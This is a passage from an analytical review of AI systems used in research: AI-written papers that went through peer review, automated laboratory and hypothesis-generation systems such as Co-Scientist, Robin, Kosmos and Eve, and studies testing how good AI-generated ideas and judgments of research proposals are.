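The first paper's average of 6.33 placed it in the top 45% of the 43 submissions. According to Yamada and colleagues, the organisers said they would in all likelihood have accepted it. However, the team withdrew it before the final step, when the organisers weigh the reviews. Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) acknowledges that the organisers could still have rejected it. One reviewer rated the pest paper as highly as anyone rated the successful paper, which shows how much depends on the choice of reviewer.

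### What the successful paper found

The successful paper reported a test of whether a change to training helps neural networks handle new combinations of familiar parts. Someone who can add and multiply can work out an expression they have never seen, such as (2 + 3) × 4, but networks often do this poorly. The system trained an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a sequence one symbol at a time, on artificial arithmetic expressions, and penalised large changes in the network's representation from one symbol to the next. The penalty did not significantly improve results on the test expressions and sometimes made learning worse.

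In its own checks, the team found that about 57% of the test expressions also appeared in the training data, because the program generated both sets at random without removing duplicates. This weakened even the negative result, since a network could have answered more than half of the test correctly by memorising its training data. The test was therefore a poor measure of the ability the paper was about, and could have hidden a real benefit.

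The paper was also unclear about its method. Readers could easily think the penalty applied to the LSTM's hidden states, its running memory of the sequence, but the code applied it to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent individual symbols. In a review reproduced in *The AI Scientist-v2*, the reviewer who gave the paper a 7 described the penalty as applying to the hidden state, and could not easily have found the discrepancy from the text. Another reviewer gave a 6 but reported low confidence, which on the workshop's form meant they had quite likely misunderstood central parts of the paper.

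The errors visible in the paper's text included crediting the LSTM to a 2016 textbook instead of the 1997 paper that introduced it, and misinterpreting one of the paper's charts. The team considered the paper good enough for the workshop, but judged that none of the three papers met the standard of ICLR's main conference.

### What one success in three shows

The workshop accepted 70% of submissions. If three papers each had a 70% chance, independently of one another, the probability of at most one acceptance would be

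0.3³ + 3 × 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.027 + 0.189 = 0.216

or about 22%. Three average submissions would therefore do this badly more than one time in five, so the result doesn't show that the system's papers were worse than average. It doesn't show that they were as good, either. With only three papers, a standard 95% confidence interval for the system's acceptance rate runs from about 1% to 91%.

The interval also applies only to papers selected by people, who submitted three of 37 drafts. The rest would probably have done worse. Yamada and colleagues point out that the system would have produced the same three papers without the filtering, along with many others. That is a fair defence of the claim that the papers were AI-written, but judging the quality of a typical paper would require scores for the unselected ones. The team said they only wanted to find out whether the system could produce at least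 one paper that passed review.

Outside researchers were not very impressed. In Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn't ready*, Jodi Schneider, an information scientist, says that a mediocre graduate student could also get one paper in three into such a workshop. But she adds that a student might need a semester to write a first accepted workshop paper. The system took up to 15 hours, and Jeff Clune, one of its creators, estimates the cost at about $140. That figure is for one paper, so each accepted paper costs more when discarded drafts and rejected papers are included.

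### Carl and Zochi

Autoscience had announced a similar success for its system, Carl, in early March 2025. ICLR workshops accepted three of Carl's four papers in Tiny Papers, a track for very short papers. AI News' *Autoscience Carl* (2025) describes "minimal human involvement", but people did more than they had for Sakana's papers. They wrote the related work sections, polished the language and corrected citations and formatting, according to Sakana AI's account of its own experiment. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) adds that people had to approve Carl's output before the experiments, before the writing and after the paper was finished.

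The two companies disagreed about whose result was more impressive. Sakana AI noted that the Tiny Papers track had lower requirements than most workshop tracks and that Carl's reviewers had, on average, recommended rejection. Autoscience replied that Carl had a higher acceptance rate, had passed the final decision stage and had not relied on a workshop for negative results, as Buntz reports in *Startup Autoscience says its AI agent Carl just wrote the first academically peer-reviewed paper* (2025). The difference in acceptance rates is weak evidence that Carl was better, because if the two systems' seven papers had all been equally likely to be accepted, a split of the four acceptances at least this favourable to Carl would still have occurred 37% of the time.

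An improved version of Carl later wrote a full-length paper that another ICLR workshop track accepted. The paper reported that a simple program could use a language model's internal activity at the start of the text to predict, with 93.1% accuracy, whether the model would refuse a request. Autoscience said that people had edited only the citations and formatting.

In 2025, the main conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the leading venue for research on language processing, accepted a paper by Intology's system, Zochi. ACL (2025) reports more than 8,300 submissions and 1,700 acceptances at the main conference, a rate of about 20%. Acceptance there is therefore stronger evidence than acceptance at a workshop that takes 70% of submissions, but a single paper is little evidence of how often Zochi could repeat the result.

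In its announcement, reproduced in *zochi publishes a paper*, Intology calls Zochi the first AI system to pass peer review "independently" at a conference of this rank. However, Scientific American reports that people verified results before submission and corresponded with reviewers. Luo and colleagues report that Zochi also had the same three approval points as Carl. A person who checks the results can stop a faulty paper, and a good answer to a reviewer can change the decision, so the acceptance is evidence about what Zochi and its developers can do together.

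### Reviewers' consent

Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* (2026) reports that Carl's reviewers did not know they were reading an AI system's work. They therefore could not decline. Reviewers usually work unpaid, as a service to other researchers, and a company that submits AI-written papers without telling them is using their time to test its product. The ethics board that approved Sakana's experiment treated the reviewers as human participants in a study, who should be informed and given a choice.

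Eliot Cowan, Autoscience's founder, told Buntz that peer review builds credibility for automated researchers as it does for people, and that the papers contribute to the scientific community. According to ChadGPT's *Meet Carl*, Autoscience argued that it shouldn't matter who or what produced research that meets scientific standards, as long as AI-written work is clearly identified. The company withdrew Carl's papers from the workshops and called for new guidelines.

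Cowan's argument justifies having the papers reviewed, but not hiding from reviewers that AI wrote them. One possible defence of hiding this is that a warning could bias the reviews. Sakana's experiment largely avoided this problem by telling reviewers that the pool included a few AI-written papers without identifying them. The warning may have made reviewers more suspicious of every paper, but they would have had no reason to treat the AI-written ones differently unless they could recognise them.

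### A conference for AI authors

James Zou of Stanford University and colleagues held Agents4Science, an online conference, in October 2025. An AI system had to be the main author of each paper, with people as co-authors. AI systems wrote the first reviews, and human experts then assessed the leading papers. The conference received more than 300 submissions and accepted 48.

Authors had to state how much people and AI had contributed to the hypothesis, the experiments, the analysis and the writing. These statements are more detailed than a label such as "AI-generated", although the organisers had to rely on what authors told them. Acceptance is hard to compare with acceptance at ICLR or ACL, because AI reviewers helped decide which papers went forward, and automated reviewers have often been generous to AI-written papers.

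### Disclosure rules and the rise in submissions

Most conferences have taken the opposite approach. Yanan Sui, the senior workshop chair for ICLR 2026, told Scientific American that the main conference does not allow purely AI-written papers and that authors must explain how they used AI. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) reports that ICLR would reject papers without review if it found "concrete evidence" of undisclosed AI use. Sui acknowledged that conferences usually lack reliable tools to detect such use, so the rules depend heavily on authors' honesty.

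Sakana AI adds a watermark to its system's papers and recommends that others do the same, but a dishonest author could use a system that doesn't add one. Luo and colleagues propose that anyone submitting AI-generated research include the code and full logs with the paper. They had a language model look for faults in papers by AI systems. It was right 51% of the time when given only the paper, which is close to chance, and 74% of the time when also given the logs and code. Reviewers with the logs and code could have found the duplicated test expressions in Sakana's successful paper, but few reviewers have time to check them.

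*Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is* (2026) describes a "review death spiral", in which overloaded reviewers make more mistakes, which encourages people to submit weak papers in the hope of getting lucky. It cites reports that ACL's latest round had more than 17,000 submissions, up from about 10,000 in the previous one. The journal TMLR was receiving 500 papers every 19 days, compared with about every 60 days before.

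Luo and colleagues warn that the publicity around AI-written papers gives unscrupulous researchers a reason to submit such work under their own names. The low cost of generating papers strengthens that incentive. Suppose someone generates 20 papers at $140 each, and each has a 5% chance of acceptance. They would spend $2,800 for a 64% chance of at least one acceptance, and reviewers would have to read all 20 papers.

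Fully automated papers probably account for only a small part of the rise so far. According to Plagiarism Today, very few of the papers submitted to ICLR 2026 were entirely AI-written, and only 9% were more than half AI-written. Detection is imperfect, but these estimates suggest that most of the extra papers come from people who use AI to help them write and do research faster.

Reviewers use AI too, and conferences have begun to enforce limits on this. In 2026, ICML, another leading machine-learning conference, had one policy that banned reviewers from using language models and another that let them use the models to understand a paper and polish a review. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) reports that 398 reviewers broke the rules they had agreed to. These people were reviewing in connection with papers submitted to the same conference, and ICML rejected those 497 papers,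 about 2% of all submissions.

The archive arXiv does not use peer review, but its moderators check submissions and have faced a similar increase. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026), arXiv reported that monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026, and that moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". From October 1, it limited each submitter to two papers a month, a limit it called a stopgap response to AI.

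Submissions still rose to a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The limit may have prevented a larger rise, and one month is too short to judge it. But it restricts only people who would otherwise submit more than two papers a month, so it can do little about growth from many people each submitting one or two.

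## Discovery systems in biology and chemistry (2023 to 2026)

The AI-written papers that went to peer review described experiments that a computer could run on its own. In chemistry and biology, a person or a machine also has to mix chemicals, grow cells and measure the results. News reports of an "AI discovery" in these fields often leave out who chose the problem, who did the physical work and what the experiment confirmed, all of which differ a lot between systems.

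### Known reactions and disputed materials

Coscientist, which Daniil Boiko and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University described in *Nature* in 2023, was one of the first systems to let a language model operate laboratory equipment. According to King, it combined language models with web and documentation searches, code execution and laboratory automation. In the main demonstration, people asked for Suzuki and Sonogashira couplings, two reactions that join carbon-based molecules. The base model, GPT-4, looked up suitable conditions, chose ingredients from a supplied stock, calculated the volumes and wrote code for a liquid-handling robot. When its code for a heating device failed, it read the manual and corrected the code. People carried the plates between machines, and chemical analysis found the expected product of each reaction. The demonstration showed that a language model could turn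 a short request into a working procedure, though for reactions that chemists had used since the 1970s.

In the same year, the A-Lab team at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory made a bolder claim, reporting that its automated laboratory had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. The targets were inorganic compounds that calculations predicted to be stable and that the team believed nobody had made. Machine-learning models trained on published recipes proposed ingredients and temperatures, robots mixed and heated the powders, and an X-ray instrument measured the products. If a recipe failed, a program used the result to choose another. *BrainPilot* (2026) still cites the A-Lab as an example of a laboratory that runs experiments from end to end.

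The dispute is about whether the powders contained new materials. X-rays scatter off a crystal in a pattern that depends on how its atoms are arranged, so a match with the predicted pattern suggests that the intended compound was made. But two arrangements can produce nearly the same pattern. For example, the predicted structure might have two metals in alternating positions, while a known compound has them mixed at random over those positions. In a 2024 critique, Robert Palgrave of University College London, Leslie Schoop of Princeton University and colleagues argued that about two-thirds of the A-Lab's successes were probably known compounds of this mixed kind. *Google’s latest AI upgrade gives scientists superpowers* (Griffin, 2025) reports Palgrave's overall conclusion that none of the materials was new.

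Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab team, replied that a person could analyse the X-ray data more carefully, but that the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. The demonstration partly succeeded, because the robots did run the syntheses. His reply is a weaker defence of the team's claim to have made new materials, because that claim depended on the automated analysis.

### Hypotheses ranked by tournament

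Google's Co-Scientist does no laboratory work. A scientist enters a research goal in ordinary language, and the system returns a ranked list of hypotheses with suggested experiments. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, describe a group of agents, all based on Gemini 2.0 in their tests. A supervisor agent divides the computing time among the others, which have different jobs:

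- Generation. One agent searches the literature, simulates debates between experts and writes the first hypotheses.
- Reflection. Another reviews each hypothesis, first quickly and then with a literature search. It also splits the hypothesis into separate assumptions and checks each one.
- Ranking. A third holds a tournament in which hypotheses compete in pairs.
- Evolution. A fourth combines, simplifies or rewrites the leading hypotheses, and the new versions enter the tournament.

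Two more agents support the process. The first groups similar hypotheses so that the system can compare them with each other and easily find duplicates. The second looks for recurring criticisms and adds them to the other agents' prompts, which lets the system improve during a run without retraining.

The tournament uses Elo ratings, which come from chess. Every new hypothesis starts at 1,200. If hypotheses A and B have ratings R(A) and R(B), the standard formula gives A an expected score of

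1 / (1 + 10^((R(B) − R(A)) / 400))

A new hypothesis rated 1,200 has an expected score of 0.36 against one rated 1,300. After the match, each rating changes in proportion to the difference between the actual and expected scores. With a step size of 32, a common choice in chess, the new hypothesis gains 32 × 0.64, or about 20 points, if it wins, and the higher-rated one loses the same amount. In Co-Scientist, a language model picks the winner. It compares the leading hypotheses through a debate of several turns and weaker ones only briefly.

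Across 203 research goals, the ratings of the best hypotheses kept rising as the system ran longer. Gemini both writes and judges the hypotheses, so the rising ratings show that later hypotheses are better at winning Gemini's debates, which is only indirect evidence that they are better science. For 11 goals, experts ranked Co-Scientist's answer and those of three ordinary language models from 1 (best) to 4. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, but random ranking would give 2.5, and with only 11 goals a difference that small could easily be luck. Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge that this evaluation was too small for reliable conclusions.

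### Drugs for leukaemia and liver fibrosis

Laboratory tests provide stronger evidence. Google's researchers and their medical collaborators asked Co-Scientist which existing drugs might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. Oncologists picked five of the 30 top-ranked candidates for laboratory tests, and three slowed the growth of cancer cells in dishes. The most potent, binimetinib, had already shown limited benefit in a trial with patients whose leukaemia had resisted treatment or returned. Co-Scientist suggested using it earlier in the disease.

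The researchers then asked the system for candidates with no previous laboratory evidence against this leukaemia. Experts chose three, and one, KIRA6, had a clear effect. It blocks a protein involved in cells' response to stress. Other researchers had already considered that protein as a target in this leukaemia, and the system rated its own idea as moderately novel. The table gives the nanomolar concentration of KIRA6 that produced half its maximum effect in each kind of cell. A lower concentration means the cells are more sensitive.

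| Cells | Type | Concentration (nM) |
|---|---|---|
| KG-1a | Leukaemia | 10 |
| NOMO-1 | Leukaemia | 144 |
| TK6 | Non-leukaemia control | 180 |
| HL-60 | Leukaemia | 870 |
| MOLM-13 | Leukaemia | 1,750 |

Gottweis and colleagues emphasise that KG-1a leukaemia cells were 18 times as sensitive to KIRA6 as the control cells, which could allow a dose that kills the cancer and spares healthy tissue. But two of the other three leukaemia lines were less sensitive than the control cells, and the third was only slightly more sensitive. The researchers suggest that KIRA6 may work best on primitive, stem-like leukaemia cells such as KG-1a. This is a reasonable hypothesis to test next, but it rests on one of the four cell lines.

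Four of the eight single drugs slowed the cells. A figure caption in the *Nature* paper nevertheless states that laboratory experiments verified all the system's hypotheses. The researchers also tested seven drug combinations. In MOLM-13 cells, the drugs mostly strengthened one another's effects, but in KG-1a cells they did so in some combinations and weakened one another's effects in others.

In a separate study published in 2025, researchers used Co-Scientist to look for treatments for liver fibrosis, in which scar tissue builds up after long-term damage. They had already decided to investigate proteins that regulate genes without changing the DNA sequence, and used a single prompt, according to PsyPost's *Google’s AI co-scientist just solved a biological mystery*. Experts selected three top-ranked hypotheses, and the team tested corresponding drugs on liver organoids, which are small lab-grown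 models of the organ. The drugs for two of the hypotheses reduced fibrosis without harming the cells. One was vorinostat, which US regulators have approved for a type of cancer. Thakur (2026) points out in *When AI Starts Suggesting What Scientists Should Test Next* that organoids reproduce only some features of a real liver, so neither result shows that a drug would help patients.

### How much of the gene-transfer answer was already known

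Co-Scientist's most famous result concerns how genes for drug resistance spread between bacteria. Phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, have a head that holds DNA and a tail that injects it. Some pieces of bacterial DNA, called cf-PICIs, make their own heads but no tails. A team at Imperial College London had spent years trying to explain why the same cf-PICIs appear in many species, even though a phage tail fits only certain bacteria. *ay ay ay ai* explains that the team's experiments showed that the heads leave the cell without tails and then attach to tails released from other cells, including cells of other species.

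The team put the question to Co-Scientist before publishing the answer. Within two days, the system produced its top-ranked hypothesis, that cf-PICIs interact with the tails of different phages to reach more hosts. In *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer*, Gottweis, Penades and colleagues (2025) explain that they used a question with an unpublished answer because it can take decades to find out whether a new hypothesis is right.

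Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025) notes that the researchers had withheld their results because of a pending patent, and concludes that Co-Scientist could not have had access to them. That is probably true, but the system had much of what it needed to infer them. The material it was given included the team's 2023 paper on how these elements steal phage tails. The researchers then believed that the elements took tails only from phages infecting the same cell. Co-Scientist still had to infer that the elements could also use tails from outside the cell. José Penadés, who co-led the research, has said that all the pieces were already public and that the system put them together.

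The question itself also gave the system useful information. Imperial College London's *Google's AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers* reports that Penadés deliberately chose a question his team had already explored. The prompt therefore directed the system to a puzzle that had an answer, and specified that the range of hosts needed explaining. A scientist working in 2023 would have had to pick that puzzle out of many. Although Gottweis and colleagues write that the system had "only minimal background information", a short prompt and one relevant paper can contain most of an answer.

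Co-Scientist still deserves some credit, because the Imperial researchers had written the same 2023 paper and their assumption about tails from the same cell seems to have held them back. The system may have succeeded because it didn't apply that assumption. Ignoring assumptions would help when they are wrong but produce bad hypotheses when they are right, and a single question can't show how often each happens. The experiments also came before the hypothesis, so the system didn't save the team any laboratory work.

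### Robin and a drug for the eye

Robin, from FutureHouse, can also analyse experimental results and use them to propose the next experiment. Its literature-search agents build on the laboratory's work on PaperQA2, and another agent, Finch, analyses the data. People chose the disease to study, dry age-related macular degeneration, which gradually damages central vision. They also did all the physical work, from growing cells to measuring their response.

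Robin used the literature to propose helping a layer of cells behind the retina take up and break down debris, a process called phagocytosis, and then suggested drugs to test. The drugs people tested in the first round included Y-27632, which blocks ROCK enzymes that help control a cell's internal structure. Robin recommended measuring which genes were active in the treated cells, and the analysis showed increased activity of *ABCA1*, a gene for a protein that moves fats out of cells. Thakur describes this as a clue to how the treatment might work, not proof.

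In the next round, Robin proposed two more candidates, KL001 and ripasudil. Ripasudil, a ROCK inhibitor that doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma, increased phagocytosis in the laboratory cells, and a further test showed that it also raised *ABCA1* activity. The experiments did not test whether ripasudil slows vision loss in animals or people.

Finch also needed prompts designed by experts to give reliable results, and it could handle only two types of data, according to *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* (2025). Clinical Laboratory International reports that human analysts later confirmed Finch's conclusions.

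FutureHouse presented ripasudil as a new candidate for dry macular degeneration. Critics replied that researchers had already studied ROCK inhibitors in these retinal cells and considered them as treatments for the disease. Both can be right, because FutureHouse's claim is about one drug and the critics' is about the class it belongs to. The order of Robin's experiments supports the critics' view that the step was small, because once Y-27632 had worked, an eye drug that blocks the same enzymes was a natural thing to try next. Ripasudil may still be a useful suggestion, since doctors already have experience of its safety in the eye.

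### Kosmos and its shared record

Kosmos, a 2025 system from Edison Scientific, analyses existing data. The company grew out of FutureHouse. A scientist supplies a dataset and a broad goal. In each cycle, several agents analyse the data and search the literature in parallel, and add their findings to a structured record called a world model. Kosmos uses this record to choose the agents' tasks for the next cycle. A literature search can therefore follow up a pattern that another agent found in the data, without every agent having to read all of the others' work.

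This allows long runs. *Kosmos* (2025) reports that the system can work for up to 12 hours and start 200 separate agent runs, and that on average it reads 1,500 papers and executes 42,000 lines of code. Every statement in its final report cites either a paper or the code behind it. Independent scientists checked 102 statements from these reports:

| Type of statement | Judged accurate |
|---|---|
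| Result of a data analysis | 85.5% |
| Claim from the literature | 82.1% |
| Interpretation that combines findings | 57.9% |
| All statements | 79.4% |

The interpretations are usually what a scientist wants from such a report, but they were the least reliable part. Only 19 of the statements were interpretations, so their true accuracy could be between about a third and four-fifths. A report with 25 statements would probably contain about five wrong ones, which the reader would have to identify.

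Collaborators estimated that a 20-cycle Kosmos run did about six months' worth of their own research, a figure that *Practical Use of Advanced AI Frameworks on Real-Life Scientific Problems* repeats. The estimate depends on their memory of how long such work takes, and it doesn't measure how much of the work was worth doing. The developers highlight seven findings, four of which they consider new. The other three matched results that other scientists had already obtained but that Kosmos had not accessed during its runs. These matches are good evidence that Kosmos can reach sound conclusions from data, although people chose both the data and the goal.

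### The Virtual Lab's nanobodies

Kyle Swanson, James Zou and colleagues published the Virtual Lab in *Nature* in 2025. As *AI for Biologists* (2026) describes it, one agent acts as the principal investigator, or head of the laboratory, and others act as specialists. They hold written meetings with another agent that serves as a critic. The human researchers asked for antibodies or similar molecules that would bind to new variants of the COVID-19 virus. The agents chose to work on nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments, and decided to modify four existing ones rather than design new ones. They also chose to combine three established programs that evaluate changes to a protein, predict its structure and estimate how strongly it binds.

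The process produced 92 designs, which people made and tested. Most were stable enough to work with. Two bound a recent variant better than the nanobodies they came from did, while still binding strongly to the original virus's spike protein. To work as treatments, they would also have to stop infection and be safe. It is hard to say how much the agents' meetings contributed, because the established programs did much of the selection.

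### Eve with a language model

The robot scientist Eve was built to search for drugs and now also tests hypotheses about yeast with help from language models. *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge* (Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues, 2026) describes the new system, which Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden announced in September 2026.

The system generates its hypotheses without a language model. A program first searches a database of about 60,000 facts about yeast for logical rules, such as which genetic changes make cells sensitive to lithium. A statistical model then links those rules to measured levels of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. This produced 1,933 simple hypotheses, for example that yeast with less arginine is less resistant to lithium. The researchers can trace each hypothesis to the facts behind it because it has a precise logical form.

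GPT-4o turns a hypothesis into an experiment. One agent writes several plans, a second picks the best, and a third converts it into machine-readable instructions. If the instructions fail a check, the third agent rewrites them up to three times. Robots then grow yeast for 20 hours with a harmful substance, an added nutrient, both or neither, and measure growth and the chemicals inside the cells. Another amino acid serves as a control to show whether the effect is specific. People prepare stock solutions, sometimes move plates or data between machines, and review each plan for safety.

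The table shows the nine hypotheses that Brunnsåker and colleagues evaluated. "Better" means that the nutrient helped the yeast to withstand the stress.

| Added nutrient | Stress | Predicted effect | Observed effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arginine | Caffeine | Worse | Worse |
| Glutamate | Spermine | Worse | Worse |
| Glutamate | Formic acid | Worse | Better |
| Glutamine | Acetic acid | Better | Worse |
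| Lysine | High sugar | Worse | Better |
| Arginine | Lithium | Better | Unclear |
| Proline | Lactic acid | Better | Unclear |
| Aminoadipate | Formic acid | Better | Better |
| Proline | Formic acid | Worse | Unclear |

Three of the nine predictions were right, three were the reverse of what happened, and three had no clear outcome. The system therefore found real interactions, some apparently new, but there is little sign that it could predict their direction. The sample is small, and a better method might still show a modest advantage across many more tests.

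The arginine result is the strongest. Caffeine alone reduced growth by 53%, and each added unit of arginine cut growth by a further 19% beyond their separate effects. At five units, this extra reduction compounds to about 65%, compared with 32% for the control amino acid. Arginine also built up inside the cells, as the hypothesis required. With glutamate and spermine, growth fell as predicted, but glutamate did not clearly build up, so another substance may be responsible.

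The aminoadipate finding came from a second round, after the first formic acid prediction failed. The system looked for chemicals in the cells that were associated with better growth under formic acid stress, and aminoadipate was the highest-ranked one available in the laboratory. It partly protected the yeast, with growth about 7% higher per unit than the separate effects of the two substances would predict. Both are toxic on their own, which makes their combined effect harder to interpret.

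People chose to study yeast and set the form a hypothesis could take, while the system chose the specific hypotheses. The university's announcement, *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026), quotes senior researcher Ross King as saying that people remain essential for setting priorities, interpreting the wider significance of results and overseeing ethics.

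### Why slow tests keep the loop open

Adam had closed the loop between hypothesis and experiment, but only three of these seven systems did so, even in part:

| System | Chose the problem | Did the physical work | Results guided the next experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coscientist | People | Robots; people moved plates | No, in the main demonstration |
| A-Lab | People | Robots | Yes, after failed recipes |
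| Co-Scientist | People | People | No |
| Robin | People | People | Yes, over a few steps |
| Kosmos | People | None; used existing data | No new experiments |
| Virtual Lab | People | People | No |
| Eve in 2026 | People set the field, the system chose hypotheses | Mostly robots | Yes, once |

Ding and colleagues count a loop as externally validated only if a physical measurement or an independent checker, rather than the system's own score, determines whether the next hypothesis changes. They exclude ChatBattery, a system for designing battery materials, because its laboratory test came only at the end. They contrast it with CAMEO, a materials system in which each measurement helps select the next experiment. By the same reasoning, Co-Scientist's drug work would not count, because the drugs were tested only as a final check.

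Slow testing is one reason why so few systems go further. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) compares biomedicine with mathematics and program search, where a computer can check a candidate almost immediately and at negligible cost. FunSearch could make millions of attempts. A robot that grows yeast for 20 hours per run could complete fewer than 450 consecutive runs in a year, although each run can include many samples. Experiments with animals or patients take far longer.

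Each biological test also gives only partial information. Suppose one in ten of a system's hypotheses is true, and a cell test is positive for 80% of the true ones and 20% of the false ones. After one positive test, the chance that a hypothesis is true is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18), or 31%. A second independent positive result raises it to 64%, and a third to 88%. If each test takes a month, the system needs three months to become fairly confident about one hypothesis. Zitnik argues that systems will have to learn over days to months from sparse, delayed and noisy feedback.

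Generating more hypotheses doesn't solve this problem. *When Should an AI Scientist Stop?* (2026) argues that language models already propose more experiments than a laboratory can run, so the difficulty is choosing the informative ones and recognising when no available explanation fits. Experts did much of the choosing in the Co-Scientist and fibrosis studies, so the results partly measure their judgement. Faster laboratories and quicker recruitment for clinical trials would help, but neither would make cells grow or diseases progress more quickly. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* suggests that AI could support recruitment by matching patients' records to trials.

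Zitnik envisages scientists choosing the experiments and AI keeping a record that links every result to the hypothesis behind it. Eve's database already does something similar. When the system proposed that proline makes yeast less resistant to formic acid, it found that proline had been the control in the aminoadipate experiment. The stored data showed no such effect, so the laboratory could give the hypothesis a lower priority without growing more yeast.

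## Outside tests of ideas, methods and reasoning (2025 to 2026)

Laboratories can test only a few of the hypotheses that AI systems propose, so someone usually has to judge an idea before trying it. Machine learning experiments are cheaper, and researchers in that field have tested ideas to see whether the early judgments were right. Others have examined how research agents choose their data and results and treat evidence as they work.

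### Ideas before and after the experiment

Chenglei Si and colleagues ran two studies comparing ideas from a language model with ideas from human experts. In the first, published in 2024, their system retrieved related papers, generated 4,000 short ideas on each topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a Swiss tournament, which compares each idea with others that have a similar record of wins. Reviewers who did not know who or what had written the ideas rated the model's as more novel than the experts'.

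For the second study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), the team recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each of them an idea, written by either an expert or the model. They carried out the ideas, and reviewers scored the finished work. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which maps how research ideas develop, lists the average change in score on a ten-point scale:

| Criterion | Model's ideas | Experts' ideas |
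|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

Before the experiments, the model's ideas scored higher than the experts' ideas on expected effectiveness (6.00 versus 4.83). Afterwards they scored lower (4.13 versus 4.78), although this difference was not statistically significant when each idea counted once. The experiments clearly removed the model's advantage, but they are weaker evidence that the experts' ideas were better.

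Si and colleagues ruled out two explanations for the drop in the model's scores: that the researchers altered its ideas while carrying them out, and that they replaced the planned evaluation with a different one. They attribute the drop instead to what reviewers could see. A reviewer of a proposal has to guess whether the method will work, while a reviewer of a finished study can see the results and tends to apply a stricter standard. But the stricter standard applied to both groups of ideas, and only the model's scores fell much, so its ideas must have looked better as proposals than they were.

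The way the system picked its ideas may have contributed. It chose from thousands of candidates by how good they looked, which favours ideas that look better than they are, just as picking the highest of many validation scores favours lucky programs. An expert who writes one proposal does not select ideas this way. If this is part of the cause, generating more ideas without a better way to judge them would make the problem worse.

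Si and colleagues suggest training models to predict the results of experiments, and feeding the results of real experiments back into the next round of ideas. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can tell a sound plan from a flawed one before it is carried out. It uses 1,099 machine-learning proposals reconstructed from papers submitted to ICLR, with the reviewers' soundness scores as the correct answers. The reviewers had read the complete papers, so some of their scores may reflect problems that nobody could have seen in the proposal.

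### Reused ideas

Another weakness of novelty ratings is that a reviewer who has never seen the original work will think a borrowed idea is new. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, therefore asked 13 experts to look for existing work that resembled 50 research documents written by language models, rather than rate the documents' novelty. The experts judged 12 of the 50 documents (24%) to be either paraphrases, in which each part of the method matched a part of an earlier one, or significantly borrowed from earlier work.

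None of these documents credited the original sources, and they passed the plagiarism checks built into the systems that wrote them. In separate experiments, Gupta and Pruthi had a language model copy ideas deliberately, and automated detectors also did poorly at catching the copies. Such detectors tend to miss copying when a text describes the same method in different words.

Whether to call this plagiarism is disputed. Plagiarism usually means presenting someone else's work as one's own, but two researchers can arrive at the same method independently. A language model may have seen the earlier paper in training, or may have combined the same well-known parts in the same obvious way, and the finished text looks alike in both cases. Luo and colleagues note that papers that recycle ideas without credit raise the question of how to define plagiarism for AI systems.

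The objection affects blame more than the value of the ideas, since a scientist who wants something new is no better off if the overlap was accidental. But we can't tell whether 24% is unusually high without knowing how many human proposals would be found to overlap with earlier work in an equally thorough search. With only 50 documents, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 14% to 37%.

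### Choosing between safety proposals

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) built Anthropic's *TASTE* benchmark to measure the ability to judge AI safety research proposals, which is a separate skill from writing them. They started with 93 proposals written by people and had Claude Opus 4.6 infer the questions that might have prompted them. After discarding some questions and adding their own, they had 45, and Opus 4.6 wrote three new proposals for each. Ten safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them scored each set, first alone and then after discussing it in pairs.

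The researchers often disagreed. Their preferences between two proposals matched those of other researchers 53% of the time before discussion and 49% after, both close to chance. Agreement rose to 68% when Baig and colleagues kept only the preferences that a researcher felt strongly confident about after discussion. They then required a gap of at least two points between the scores and limited how often any proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs.

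The estimate that people would agree with 77% of these choices is indirect, because for many pairs no other researcher had scored both proposals. Baig and colleagues instead took a score for each proposal from a randomly chosen researcher outside the original discussion and checked which was higher. On the 50 pairs where one other researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%.

Claude Fable 5 matched the researchers' choices most often, 60% of the time when it reasoned at length and 48% when it reasoned briefly. With only 92 pairs, a model that guessed could easily score between 40% and 60%, and every other model scored in that range. Baig and colleagues note that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance at judging proposals, although both were among the leaders on general tests of agents.

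Some errors had identifiable causes. Changing the order of two proposals could move a model's stated preference by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how closely a proposal answered the original question, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Its overall score of 60% implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs that answered the same question. When Baig and colleagues removed the question from the prompt, models' scores on those 18 pairs rose by 17 points.

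A commenter on LessWrong's page for *TASTE* objected that neither people nor models had enough time or resources to form a considered opinion. The schedule supports this for the researchers, who had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals and another 60 to discuss them, or ten minutes per proposal. The models had no web search.

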